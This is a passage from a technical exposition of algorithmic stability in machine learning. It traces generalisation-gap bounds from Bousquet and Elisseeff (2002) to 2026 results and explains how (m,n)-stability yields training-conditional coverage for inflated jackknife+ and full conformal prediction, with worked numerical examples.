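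*An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) notes that hypothesis stability implies error stability when error stability is averaged over training sets. It does not imply error stability as Bousquet and Elisseeff define it, which must hold for every training set, because an average is unaffected by training sets that have probability zero.

| If | then | Does the converse hold? |
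|---|---|---|
| removing one example changes any prediction by at most β | replacing one changes it by at most 2β | no: predicting the constant n |
| removing one example changes any prediction by at most β | the average change from removing one is at most β at new points, shared training points and the removed example | no: the mean of normally distributed labels |
| predictions have uniform stability constant u | an L-Lipschitz loss has constant at most L·u | not in general |
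| predictions have uniform stability constant u | swap-stability for m examples is at most m·u | no: the mean of normally distributed labels |
| β_out(1,n−1) = b | hypothesis stability is at most L·b for an L-Lipschitz loss | not in general |
| hypothesis stability is β | error stability, averaged over training sets, is at most β | no: switching between +1 and −1 |
| (m,n)-stability is b | swap-stability for m examples is at most 2b | no: predicting the constant n |
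| one-point stability holds at sizes n to n + m − 1 | (m,n)-stability is at most the sum | no: predicting 0 or C by parity |
| the expected change is b | a change of ε or more has probability at most b/ε | only for bounded predictions |

### The mean of 100 coin flips

One simple learning algorithm ignores the features and predicts the average label of its training set. The labels are again fair coin flips, +1 or −1. We start with n = 100 examples and add m = 25. The prediction is the same at every point, so β_out and β_in are equal, and we can calculate everything by hand.

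The mean of all 125 labels is 0.8 times the mean of the first 100 plus 0.2 times the mean of the new 25, so the prediction changes by 0.2 times the difference between those two means. The means have variances of 1/100 and 1/25, so their difference has variance 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. The change in the prediction therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.045. This change is roughly normal with mean zero, so its expected absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.036.

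To compute the chaining bound, suppose we have k labels and add one more. The mean moves by the distance between the new label and the old mean, divided by k + 1. The new label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the old mean lies between them, so the expected distance is 1. One-point stability is therefore 1/(k + 1), and the chaining bound is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/125, or about 0.22.

In the worst case, the first 100 labels are all +1 and the next 25 are all −1. The mean falls from 1 to 75/125 = 0.6, a change of 0.4.

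| Examples added to 100 | Expected change | Chaining bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| 25 | 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The worst case is twice the average for a single example and about eleven times the average for 25. In random data, some new labels pull the mean up and others pull it down, so they partly cancel and the total change grows roughly with the square root of m, as long as m is small compared with n. In the worst-case data set, all 25 pull the same way, and the total change grows roughly in proportion to m. If the labels are fair coin flips, the probability of drawing such a data set or its mirror image is 2⁻¹²⁴.

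The chaining bound starts from average changes but adds their sizes as if they all had the same direction, so it ignores any cancellation between them. How much this matters depends on the algorithm. For the nearest-neighbour rule with the same labels, the prediction can change only if one of the 25 new examples becomes the nearest neighbour, which has probability 25/125. The expected change is therefore 0.20, close to the chaining bound of 0.22, because a single large jump leaves nothing to cancel. Liang and Barber saw the same contrast in simulations with 500 examples and m up to 25, where the bound was fairly tight for nearest neighbours but much too high for ridge regression, decision trees and random forests.

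Replacing 25 of the 100 labels changes the mean by about 0.056 on average, which is within the limit of twice 0.036. In the probability version, Markov's inequality gives a loose bound of 36% on the probability of a change of more than 0.1, when the actual probability is about 2%.

The average of 0.036 is less than a tenth of the worst case of 0.40, but it assumes that the labels are independent fair coin flips. The worst-case figure holds for any labels between −1 and 1.

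## How does uniform stability bound the generalisation gap?

Uniform stability assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, so any bound derived from it holds for every distribution. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and L, and that replacing one of n training examples changes the loss at any test point by at most u. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected generalisation gap is at most u. For a single training set, the best bound that u and L alone can give is of the order

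u log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, or L if that is smaller. The bound on the expected gap has a short proof. The high-probability bound took from 2002 to 2026.

### The expected gap

The proof, from Bousquet and Elisseeff, swaps a training example with a fresh one:

1. Draw a training set S and a fresh example z, and let S′ be S with example i replaced by z.
2. The fresh example plays the same role in S′ as example i plays in S. The predictor trained on S′ therefore has the same expected loss on z as the predictor trained on S has on example i.
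3. Since z is not in S, the expected loss on new data is the expected loss on z of the predictor trained on S.
4. S and S′ differ in one example, so the losses of the two predictors on z differ by at most u. Averaging over all n choices of i, the expected loss on new data and the expected training loss also differ by at most u.

We can check this on the algorithm that predicts the average of n fair ±1 labels. If the average is m, the absolute error is 1 − m for a label of +1 and 1 + m for a label of −1. The error averages 1 on new data and 1 − m² on the training data, so the gap is m², which has expected value 1/n. Replacing one label changes m by at most 2/n, so u = 2/n, twice the expected gap.

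The gap can be negative, so Markov's inequality can't convert the bound on the expected gap into a high-probability bound (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*).

### McDiarmid's inequality and the 2002 bound

McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function f of n independent inputs. If replacing any one input changes f by at most c, then for every t > 0

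P( f ≥ E[f] + t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (nc²) ).

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which f is an average of n variables between 0 and 1, so that c = 1/n. To prove the general version, we reveal the inputs one at a time and track the expected value of f given the inputs seen so far. Each new input changes this expectation by a random step with mean zero and a range of at most c. The n steps partly cancel, so their sum is typically of order c√n instead of cn.

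Bousquet and Elisseeff applied the inequality to the generalisation gap itself:

1. Replacing one training example changes the expected loss on new data by at most u.
2. It also changes the loss on each of the other n − 1 training examples by at most u, which changes the average training loss by at most u.
3. The replaced example's own loss can change by as much as L, which adds at most L/n to the change in the average.
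4. The gap therefore changes by at most c = 2u + L/n. Its expected value is at most u, so McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ u + u√(2n log(1/δ)) + L√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Their own statement has 2β in place of u, where β is the largest change in the loss from removing an example.

The last term is sampling error, which remains even for an algorithm that always returns the same predictor. The middle term comes from the 2u in step 4, which McDiarmid's inequality multiplies by √n. The middle term is as small as the sampling error only if u is of the order L/n. If u is L/√n, the middle term is L√(2 log(1/δ)) however large n is. This is more than L for any δ below 0.6, so the bound is vacuous.

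Stability constants near 1/√n arise in ordinary problems. Feldman and Vondrák consider convex losses with slopes of at most 1 and coefficient vectors of length at most 1. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length makes the minimiser stable, with u of the order 1/(λn), but it also biases the solution, which raises the expected loss by up to the order of λ. The sum of u and this increase is smallest when λ is about 1/√n, which makes u about 1/√n as well. Gradient descent has a similar trade-off.

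### Why the factor √n is too large

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the maximum effect of one example on the gap. Some functions with the same maximum effect, such as a sum of n independent terms of size u, do fluctuate by about u√n. The gap has more structure, which *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) isolates by giving each training example its own contribution.

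To define the contribution gᵢ, replace example i with a fresh draw and train on the result. Then gᵢ is this predictor's expected loss on new data minus its loss on the original example i, averaged over the fresh draw. Since each replacement changes any loss by at most u, the average of the n contributions is within 2u of the gap. The contributions have two useful properties:

- The predictor in gᵢ never saw example i, so gᵢ averages zero over draws of example i, whatever the other examples are.
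- Replacing a different example j changes gᵢ by at most 2u.

It follows that two contributions gᵢ and gⱼ are nearly uncorrelated. Only the part of gᵢ that depends on example j can correlate with gⱼ, and only through the part of gⱼ that depends on example i. Each part is at most 2u, so the expected product of gᵢ and gⱼ is at most 4u². When we square the average of the contributions, there are fewer than n² products of different contributions and n squares of at most L² each. After division by n², the expected square is at most

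4u² + L²/n.

The typical size of the average is therefore at most 2u + L/√n, with no √n multiplying u. Bousquet and colleagues observe that the 2002 argument does not use the weak correlation. It would give the same bound even if the parts of the contributions that depend on other examples were all copies of a single random variable.

Feldman and Vondrák had already proved a bound of this kind in 2018. For L = 1, the expected square of the gap is at most 16u² + 2/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap then exceeds √((16u² + 2/n)/δ) with probability at most δ. This bound grows like 1/√δ as δ shrinks, much faster than log(1/δ).

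Using higher moments gives a bound that grows more slowly as δ shrinks. Suppose (E|gap|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ap for p = log(1/δ). Markov's inequality, applied to |gap|ᵖ, then implies that |gap| exceeds e·a·p with probability at most e⁻ᵖ = δ. A moment bound proportional to p therefore gives a high-probability bound proportional to log(1/δ), and one proportional to √p gives a bound proportional to √(log(1/δ)).

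### What each later proof changed

The 2018 paper by Feldman and Vondrák also contains a high-probability bound, which replaces u√n with √(uL). The proof borrows from differential privacy, the study of algorithms whose output reveals little about any single person's data. For L = 1 it goes as follows:

1. Imagine about 0.7/δ independent training sets. If the largest of their gaps has expected value G (counting it as zero if all are negative), then a single gap exceeds 2G with probability at most δ. It is therefore enough to bound G.
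2. Choose one of the training sets at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the gap. We can tune the rate of increase so that replacing one example changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. Because the choice is itself stable, the swapping argument still works, and the expected gap of the chosen set is at most of the order ε + u.
4. On average, the chosen gap falls short of the largest by at most the order of (u + 1/n) log(1/δ)/ε. Setting ε to balance this against step 3 makes G of the order √((u + 1/n) log(1/δ)).

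A year later, Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, gave a simpler proof of the same square-root bound. The gap on n examples is an average of gaps on blocks of k examples, with the examples outside each block held fixed. Up to small errors, a bound for k examples therefore also holds for n. The 2002 bound for k examples is about u√k + 1/√k, which reaches its minimum of 2√u at k = 1/u. If u = 0.01, blocks of 100 examples give a bound of about 0.2.

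To improve on the square root, Feldman and Vondrák also reduce the range of the loss. By McDiarmid's inequality, the loss at a given test point usually stays within about u√n of its average over training sets. They subtract that average and clamp the remainder to a window of this width. Smaller blocks allow a narrower window, and a narrower window allows smaller blocks, so the proof alternates the two steps for about log n rounds. Clamping shifts the mean, and the obvious correction can double the stability constant in every round. They avoid this doubling by letting the position of the window depend on the training set. Their stability term is u log n log(n/δ).

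Bousquet and colleagues removed the clamping and worked with moments of the contributions gᵢ. They put the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up to all n, and average each contribution over more and more of the other examples in its group. The factor log n comes from the number of doublings:

1. Going from groups of k to groups of 2k averages each contribution over k more examples. By McDiarmid's inequality, this changes the contribution by about u√(pk), measured by the p-th moment.
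2. If we fix the examples outside a group of k, the k changes in that group are independent with mean zero. Their sum is therefore only about √(pk) times as large as each one, or upk.
3. There are n/k groups, so the changes add up to at most about upn, whatever k is.
4. There are about log₂ n doublings, 14 of them for n = 10,000. Adding them up and dividing by n gives up log₂ n, and hence a stability term of the order u log n log(1/δ).

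Since the bound on the second moment has no factor log n, Bousquet and colleagues asked whether it could be removed for higher moments too. It can, as Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved in August 2026. Their proof treats all group sizes at once. They start with examples that are just coin flips, ±1, and bound the expected exponential of the sum of the contributions, leaving out the part of each that depends only on its own example. The main factor in this bound equals the expected number of fixed points of a certain random map from the 2ⁿ sign patterns to themselves. Two different patterns are rarely both fixed, so the expected number stays below a constant that does not depend on n. To extend the result to arbitrary data, they draw two copies of every example and let a coin flip choose between them.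 The final bound is

|gap| ≤ e·[ 33u log(e²/δ) + L√(2 log(e²/δ)/n) ]

with probability at least 1 − δ.

### An example with 10,000 training examples

Let L = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and u = 1/√n = 0.01, which is the stability the penalised convex problem above would have, up to constants. Without constants, the sampling term √(log(1/δ)/n) is about 0.02. The table compares the stability terms and, where the papers give constants, the whole bound.

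| Bound | Order of the stability term | Value | Whole bound with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | u√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(uL log(1/δ)) | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, second moment | u/√δ | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | u log n log(n/δ) | 1.3 | not stated |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | u log n log(1/δ) | 0.42 | not stated |
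| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | u log(1/δ) | 0.05 | 6.0 |

Ignoring constants, the stability term fell from 2.1 to 0.05 between 2002 and 2026. However, at this sample size, the 2019 bound with log(n/δ) is worse than the 2018 square-root bound.

Including the constants changes the ranking of the bounds. The loss is at most 1, so any bound above 1 is vacuous, and only the second-moment bound is informative. If u stays at 1/√n, the August 2026 bound falls below 1 at about 363,000 examples. These bounds are therefore more useful for describing how the gap scales with n, u and δ than for predicting its size in a particular problem.

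The second-moment bound loses its advantage when δ is small. Feldman and Vondrák mention tuning as one reason to want high-probability bounds, since practitioners often train with several settings and keep the one with the best training loss. If we try 100 penalties and want all 100 bounds to hold with probability 99%, each needs δ = 0.0001. Going from δ = 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles log(1/δ) but multiplies 1/√δ by ten, so the second-moment bound rises from 0.42 to 4.2.

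### A learner with a gap this large

It remained unclear whether a better proof could reduce the bound further. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020), Liu and Lu had constructed algorithms whose gap is of the order u + L/√n with constant probability. This answers the question for a fixed δ, but does not show whether u needs the factor log(1/δ). Bousquet and colleagues had found contributions gᵢ with p-th moments of the required size, but some of them were as large as nu, which a loss bounded by L does not allow.

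A natural attempt is to scale up the algorithm that predicts the average label. Let T be the sum of n fair ±1 labels. The scaled algorithm predicts uT/2 instead of T/n. Replacing a label changes T by at most 2 and the prediction by at most u. By the same calculation as before, the gap is uT²/(2n). T²/n averages 1, but it exceeds 6.6 for one training set in a hundred and 15 for one in ten thousand, so the gap grows roughly in proportion to log(1/δ).

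However, the absolute error stays between 0 and 2 only if predictions stay between −1 and 1. With u = 1/√n, the prediction reaches 1 in absolute value when |T| = 2√n, and about 5% of training sets go beyond that. If we clip the prediction at ±1, the gap becomes |T|/n, which grows only like √log(1/δ). *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains that, whatever the choice of u, clipping begins at about the point where u log(1/δ) would exceed the sampling error.

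Dewasurendra's learner avoids the problem by using a huge number of independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. All labels are zero, and the loss is the absolute error. Let p = log(1/δ), and let a feature's score be its sum over the training examples.

1. Occasionally a feature has a score of at least n/4 by luck, which means that it equals +1 in at least 5/8 of the training examples. The number of features is such that exactly one reaches this score with probability of the order e^(−p/2).
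2. The algorithm gives a feature no weight until its score is within about p/8 of n/4. Over that last stretch the weight rises from 0 to up/16. Replacing an example changes a score by at most 2, so it changes a weight by at most u.
3. The prediction starts from L/2 and subtracts a quarter of a combination of the weighted features. This combination is the largest value of weight times feature, minus the largest value of weight times the feature with its sign reversed. Unlike a sum, it can change by at most twice the largest change in any one weight, however many features there are.
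4. On new data, the lucky feature is +1 half the time, so the expected loss is still L/2. In the training set it is +1 at least 5/8 of the time, which lowers the training loss by an amount proportional to up.

The prediction at any single point moves by only about u·p, whereas the exaggerated average required u√(np), so the loss stays within its bounds. Because the probability in step 1 is larger than e⁻ᵖ, the argument can require an unusually large sampling error at the same time. That error comes from a separate part of the prediction, a random sign that training does not affect. Another part memorises a random sign attached to each training example and produces a gap of order u for moderate values of δ.

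With groups of features for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on, a single learner covers all confidence levels at once. For large enough n and every p from 1 to a small fraction of n, its gap is at least a constant times

min( L, up + L√(p/n) )

with probability at least e⁻ᵖ. This has the same form as the upper bound. The constants are far apart, though. The upper bound has a factor of about 90 in front of u log(1/δ), while the lucky feature contributes only about 0.0015 times up. In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen constructed a learner of their own in *Algorithmic Stability I*, with matching bounds for every n and every p ≥ 1.

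Such a learner is impractical because, with 4,096 training examples, the group for p = 16 alone has about 10⁵⁵ features. Dewasurendra claims only that this construction needs exponentially many features, not that every learner with such a large gap does. The result still limits a common kind of proof, in which a researcher bounds u for some algorithm and then applies a general theorem that uses only u and L. The bound in such a theorem must include the term u log(1/δ). A better bound has to use something else about the problem, such as the curvature of the loss, the distribution of the data or a limit on the number of features.

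### Rates near 1/n for excess risk

The sampling error of L√(log(1/δ)/n) stays in the bound even if u is zero. For many purposes, though, we only need the trained predictor to be nearly as good as the best one in the class, even if its training loss doesn't estimate its expected loss accurately. Its excess risk is its expected loss minus the smallest expected loss of any predictor in the class. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, showed that the excess risk can be of order log n/n with high probability.

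Suppose the algorithm returns a predictor f that minimises the training loss, and let f* be the best predictor available to it. The training loss of f is no larger than that of f*, so the excess risk of f is at most the generalisation gap of f minus that of f*. If a sample contains unusually many hard examples, both training losses rise, and much of the sampling error cancels in the difference.

How much cancels depends on how similar the two predictors' losses are on individual examples. The extra condition, a version of the Bernstein condition, is that for some constant B and every f in the class there is a best predictor f* with

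E[ (loss of f − loss of f*)² ] ≤ B × (excess risk of f).

A predictor that is nearly the best on average must then have nearly the same loss as f* on most examples. In outline, if x is the excess risk, the sampling error in the difference is of the order √(Bx log(1/δ)/n) + L log(1/δ)/n. Since x appears on both sides of the resulting inequality, we can use √(bx) ≤ x/2 + b/2 to solve for it. Up to a constant, this gives

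excess risk ≤ ( u log n + (L + B)/n ) log(1/δ).

A rate near 1/n therefore requires both u of order 1/n and the Bernstein condition. With L = B = 1, u = 1/n, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.005, ignoring constants, compared with 0.02 for the sampling error alone. If the algorithm only approximately minimises the training loss, the bound must also account for how far its training loss is above the minimum.

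The condition can fail when two very different predictors are almost equally good. Suppose a label is +1 with probability 1/2 + η and −1 otherwise, and the class contains only the constant predictions +1 and −1. Their absolute errors always differ by 2, so the left-hand side of the condition is 4, but the excess risk of predicting −1 is only 4η. B must therefore be at least 1/η. If η is 1/√n, the term B/n is at least 1/√n, so the bound no longer gives the faster rate.

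Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition. Suppose the loss on each example changes by at most G times the distance between two parameter vectors, and curves upwards everywhere with curvature at least κ. The squared difference in loss between w and the best vector w* is then at most G² times their squared distance, while the excess risk of w is at least κ/2 times that squared distance, so the condition holds with B = 2G²/κ. The minimiser of the training loss also has u of at most 4G²/(κn), so its excess risk is of the order G² log n log(1/δ)/(κn). This bound answered, up to the factor log n, a question that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and three co-authors had posed in 2009. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in *Algorithmic Stability I*.

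The sampling error also shrinks when the loss is small. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved, without the Bernstein condition, that the expected loss is at most twice the training loss plus a term of order (u log n + L/n) log(1/δ). In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the gap itself. Their bound replaces L in the sampling term with the standard deviation of the trained predictor's loss on new data, and adds a term of order L log(1/δ)/n. If L = 1 and the expected loss is 0.01, that standard deviation is at most 0.1, and the sampling term in the example falls from 0.02 to about 0.002.

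However, reducing the training loss can make an algorithm less stable. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy give the example of ridge regression, where a smaller penalty improves the fit but makes the predictor less stable. An extreme case is an algorithm that fits every training set perfectly. Suppose each label is 0 or L with equal probability, independent of continuous features, and predictions lie between 0 and L. The training error is then zero, but the expected absolute error on new data is L/2, so the expected gap is L/2. The expected gap can't exceed the uniform stability constant u, so u is at least L/2 for such an algorithm.

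## How does (m,n)-stability give training-conditional coverage?

Bounds on the generalisation gap do not directly apply to miscoverage, even though miscoverage is an expected loss. A tiny change in a prediction can turn this loss from 0 into 1, so it has no useful stability constant. The bounds also concern the losses of a single predictor, whereas a jackknife+ interval combines n predictors and its width depends on their residuals.

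Liang and Barber therefore proved coverage guarantees directly. They assume that predictions are stable on average and widen the interval using a small amount h, called the inflation. Inflated jackknife+ extends the interval by h at each end. Inflated full conformal accepts a candidate value if its residual is at most h above the usual threshold. For 500 training examples and a 90% target, that threshold is the 451st smallest training residual.

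### Why small changes in predictions matter

A variant of the clock algorithm shows why stable predictions are not enough. Suppose every response is 0, and the algorithm predicts 0.000001 when the hand is in the bad arc and 0 otherwise. Changing the training data can move a prediction by at most 0.000001, so the algorithm is extremely stable by every measure.

Full conformal still fails for nearly 5% of training sets. For those sets, the new example gets the prediction 0.000001, while at least 451 of the 500 training examples get the prediction 0 and have residuals of 0. The threshold is then 0, so the interval contains only the point 0.000001 and misses every response. Inflating the interval by 0.000001 makes it contain every response.

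Coverage depends on comparisons between residuals, and an arbitrarily small change can reverse a comparison between two nearly equal residuals. With inflation, only a change of more than h can turn a covered response into a missed one. Inflation plays the same role as the sloped loss that Bousquet and Elisseeff used for classifiers. Their bounds divide the change in the output by the width of the slope, just as the coverage theorems divide the change in the prediction by h. If the responses have a bounded density, few of them lie very close to an endpoint, so jackknife+ does not need inflation.

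### The theorem for jackknife+

Let β stand for β_out(m, n−1), the average change in the prediction at a new point when m examples join a training set of n − 1. Liang and Barber proved that, with probability at least

1 − 3δ − ∛(2β/h)

over the draw of the training set, the inflated jackknife+ interval satisfies

α(D) < α + 3√( log(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m)) ) + 2∛(2β/h).

This holds for independent examples from any distribution, any symmetric algorithm, any n, m ≥ 1, any h > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1.

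The square-root term comes from sampling and has the same form as the excess in Vovk's bound for split conformal, but with a factor of 3 and with the smaller of n and m in place of the number of held-out examples. The cube-root term comes from instability. Because β and h are both in the units of the response, their ratio doesn't depend on the choice of units. The cube root also appears in the failure probability, so greater instability loosens the bound and lowers our confidence that it holds. The training set for β has n − 1 examples because every jackknife+ fit leaves one out.

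The m additional examples are used only in the analysis. Jackknife+ never adds them, so its interval doesn't depend on m. The theorem holds for each m separately, and β is a fixed property of the algorithm and the distribution, so we can use whichever m gives the best bound.

Suppose we allow miscoverage to exceed its target by at most 10 percentage points, five from each term, and set δ = 0.01. Then n and m must both be at least about 8,300 for the sampling term, and h must be at least 128,000 times β for the stability term. The total failure probability is 5.5%. Under Vovk's bound, split conformal needs only 145 held-out examples for the same excess and failure probability, with no inflation.

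### Imagined test points

The proof starts by drawing n + m examples. The first n are the training set D, and the other m are test points used only in the proof.

With D fixed, the interval misses each test point independently with probability α(D). Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

α(D) < share of test points missed + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

It is therefore enough to show that the interval rarely misses much more than a share α of the test points.

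Here m must be large because the miscoverage rate for a single test point doesn't show how miscoverage varies between training sets. Suppose one training set in ten gives intervals that miss every test point, and the other nine give intervals that miss none. A single test point then falls outside its interval 10% of the time, just as it would if every training set had 10% miscoverage. With 100 test points for each training set, the intervals miss either all 100 or none in the first case, but usually about 10 in the second. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone makes the theorem vacuous unless m is at least 17.

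### An oracle with exchangeable residuals

The real leave-one-out residuals treat training examples and test points differently, because the predictors are fitted only to training examples. To restore the symmetry, the proof introduces an oracle that can also train on the test points. For each of the n + m examples, the oracle fits a predictor to all the others and computes the residual of the example left out. With 500 training examples and 100 test points, this gives 600 oracle residuals, each from a predictor fitted to 599 examples.

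Since the algorithm is symmetric, the oracle residuals are exchangeable, so the 100 that belong to test points are like a random sample from all 600. If 60 of the 600 residuals are unusually large, about 10 should belong to test points and about 50 to training examples. It would be very unlikely for all 60 to belong to test points.

Let a be a small margin that we choose later. The oracle misses a test point if the point's oracle residual is larger than the oracle residuals of at least a fraction 1 − α − a of the training examples.

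1. Let α′ = α + a + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), and let Q be the value that a share α′ of all n + m oracle residuals exceed (ignoring ties).
2. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for sampling without replacement. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test points with oracle residuals above Q is less than α′ + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)).
3. By the same inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, more than a share α + a of the training examples have oracle residuals above Q.
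4. In that case, a test point's oracle residual can be larger than a share 1 − α − a of the training ones only if it is above Q itself. The oracle therefore misses a share of less than α + a + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) of the test points.

The argument so far has not used stability. The clock algorithm for jackknife+ also has exchangeable oracle residuals, and its oracle misses about the right share of test points. We still have to show that the real interval behaves like the oracle. This step fails for the clock algorithm because adding m random examples moves the hand to a random position.

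### From the oracle to the real interval

For each training example j, jackknife+ fits a predictor without j and uses it to compute two residuals, Rⱼ for example j and Rᵢⱼ for test point i. If the inflated interval misses the test point, Rᵢⱼ exceeds Rⱼ by more than h for at least a fraction 1 − α of the training examples.

Now suppose that the oracle does not miss this test point. Its oracle residual R*ᵢ is then larger than R*ⱼ for less than a share 1 − α − a of the training examples. So for at least a share a of them, the real and the oracle comparisons disagree: Rᵢⱼ is more than h above Rⱼ, but R*ᵢ is no larger than R*ⱼ. This is possible only if

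|Rᵢⱼ − R*ᵢ| + |Rⱼ − R*ⱼ| > h.

(m,n)-stability limits how often this happens. Jackknife+ computes Rᵢⱼ and Rⱼ with a predictor fitted to n − 1 examples. The oracle predictor for test point i is fitted to the same n − 1 examples plus example j and the other m − 1 test points. The oracle predictor for example j is fitted to those n − 1 examples plus all m test points. None of these predictors is fitted to the example whose response it predicts, so switching to the oracle predictor changes each residual by at most β_out(m, n−1) on average.

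Markov's inequality, applied three times, turns this average into a bound on the share of test points affected. Let t = 2β/h.

1. For one test point and one training example, the total change in the two residuals exceeds h with probability at most t.
2. For one test point, the expected share of training examples with such a change is therefore at most t. The probability that this share reaches a is at most t/a.
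3. Across all m test points, the expected share affected is at most t/a. For any p between 0 and 1, the actual share exceeds t/(ap) with probability at most p.

The real interval misses at most the test points that the oracle misses plus the ones affected in this way. Adding everything up, we get

α(D) < α + 3√( log(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m)) ) + a + t/(ap),

with probability at least 1 − 3δ − p. Of the three square roots behind the factor of 3, two contain m and one contains n, so when n is much larger than m the factor is really closer to 2.

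The cube root comes from how we choose a and p at the end of the proof. We want a, p and t/(ap) all to be small, but their product is always t, so the largest is at least ∛t. Setting a = p = ∛t makes all three equal to ∛t, which gives the theorem.

If the user fixes the failure probability p in advance, the best margin is instead a = √(t/p), and the last two terms add up to 2√(t/p). With p = 0.05, keeping that sum to at most 5 percentage points requires h to be at least 64,000 times β.

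Average coverage has weaker requirements. Liang and Barber restate in their notation an earlier result for inflated jackknife+, which shows that the average miscoverage exceeds α by at most the order of √(β_out(1, n−1)/h). This requires stability only when a single example is added to the training set, because average coverage can be the same whether a few training sets give very poor coverage or many give mediocre coverage.

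### Choosing m

Increasing m shrinks the sampling term but usually increases β, because adding more examples changes the predictions more. One example is the algorithm that ignores the features and predicts the average response. If the responses are standard normal, a 90% interval has a half-width of about 1.64, and adding m examples to n changes the prediction by about 0.8√(m/(n(n + m))) on average. The table is for this algorithm with h = 0.1, a million training examples, a 90% target and δ = 0.01.

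| m | β | Sampling term | Stability term | Bound on miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.000011 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.000025 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.000056 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.00024 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The best choice is close to 5,000. Even with that choice, a million examples, and an interval 6% wider than necessary, the theorem guarantees only 63% coverage for an algorithm about as simple and stable as any.

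For this algorithm β grows like √m/n, so for a fixed h the best m is of the order √n and the excess shrinks like n^(−1/4). For the nearest-neighbour rule with coin-flip labels, β grows like m/n, so the best m is of the order n^(2/5) and the excess shrinks more slowly, like n^(−1/5). Halving the excess takes 16 times as much data for the average, 32 times as much for nearest neighbours, and four times as much for split conformal.

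### Full conformal

For inflated full conformal, Liang and Barber proved the same inequality with the same failure probability, except that β is now the in-sample stability β_in(m−1, n+1). The imagined test points and the three uses of Markov's inequality stay the same, but the oracle and the comparison change:

1. The oracle fits a single predictor to all n + m examples and computes every residual from it. These residuals are exchangeable because the algorithm is symmetric.
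2. To decide whether the interval covers a test point, we only need to know whether full conformal accepts its true response. The other candidate values don't matter.
3. When full conformal tries the true response, it fits a predictor to the n training examples and the test point, n + 1 in all. The oracle adds the other m − 1 test points.
4. Both predictors have been fitted to the test point and to every training example. All the residuals in the comparison therefore belong to examples in both training sets, and β_in measures how much their predictions change.

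With 500 training examples and 100 test points, the stability term compares a predictor fitted to 501 examples with one fitted to 600. With a single test point, no further examples are added, so β_in(0, n+1) is zero and the stability term disappears. This is consistent with full conformal having exact average coverage without any stability assumption. However, the sampling term is vacuous for m = 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for individual training sets.

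A small stability term does not guarantee useful intervals. An algorithm that memorises its training responses and predicts erratically elsewhere can have a small β_in, but full conformal is likely to give very wide intervals for it. If every training residual is zero whatever the candidate value, full conformal accepts every candidate.

### Letting m grow slowly

Both theorems are useful only when m is large, but Bian and Barber had asked about stability when one example changes. Liang and Barber showed that this one-point stability is enough in the limit of large training sets.

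The result for jackknife+ concerns two sequences. Let bₙ be an upper bound on the one-point stability β_out(1, k) at every training-set size k from n − 1 upwards, and let hₙ be the inflation. If bₙ/hₙ goes to zero, there is a sequence εₙ that also goes to zero such that

P( α(D) ≥ α + εₙ ) → 0.

The same εₙ works for all algorithms and distributions that satisfy the stability bound. The proof lets m grow, but slowly enough to keep the predictions stable:

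1. Choose m to be about √(hₙ/bₙ), which goes to infinity.
2. By the chaining bound, β_out(m, n−1) is at most m·bₙ.
3. The ratio β/h is therefore at most about m·bₙ/hₙ, or √(bₙ/hₙ), which goes to zero. This takes care of the stability term.
4. Choose δ = exp(−√min(n, m)). This goes to zero, and the sampling term becomes 3/(4 min(n, m))^(1/4), which goes to zero as well.

The convergence is slow. If bₙ/hₙ is 10⁻⁶, then m is 1,000 and εₙ is about 0.63. Getting εₙ down to 0.09 requires a ratio of 10⁻¹² and at least a million training examples. The corresponding theorem for full conformal uses β_in and has the same proof.

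If one-point stability vanishes for a particular algorithm and distribution, then some inflation h that also vanishes gives training-conditional coverage, but the theorem doesn't specify h. *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* objects that the permissible values of h depend on the model's unknown stability, so it isn't clear how to choose h in practice. It also points out that the bound is one-sided. A user who sets h very high to be safe will satisfy the theorem but may get intervals that are far too wide.

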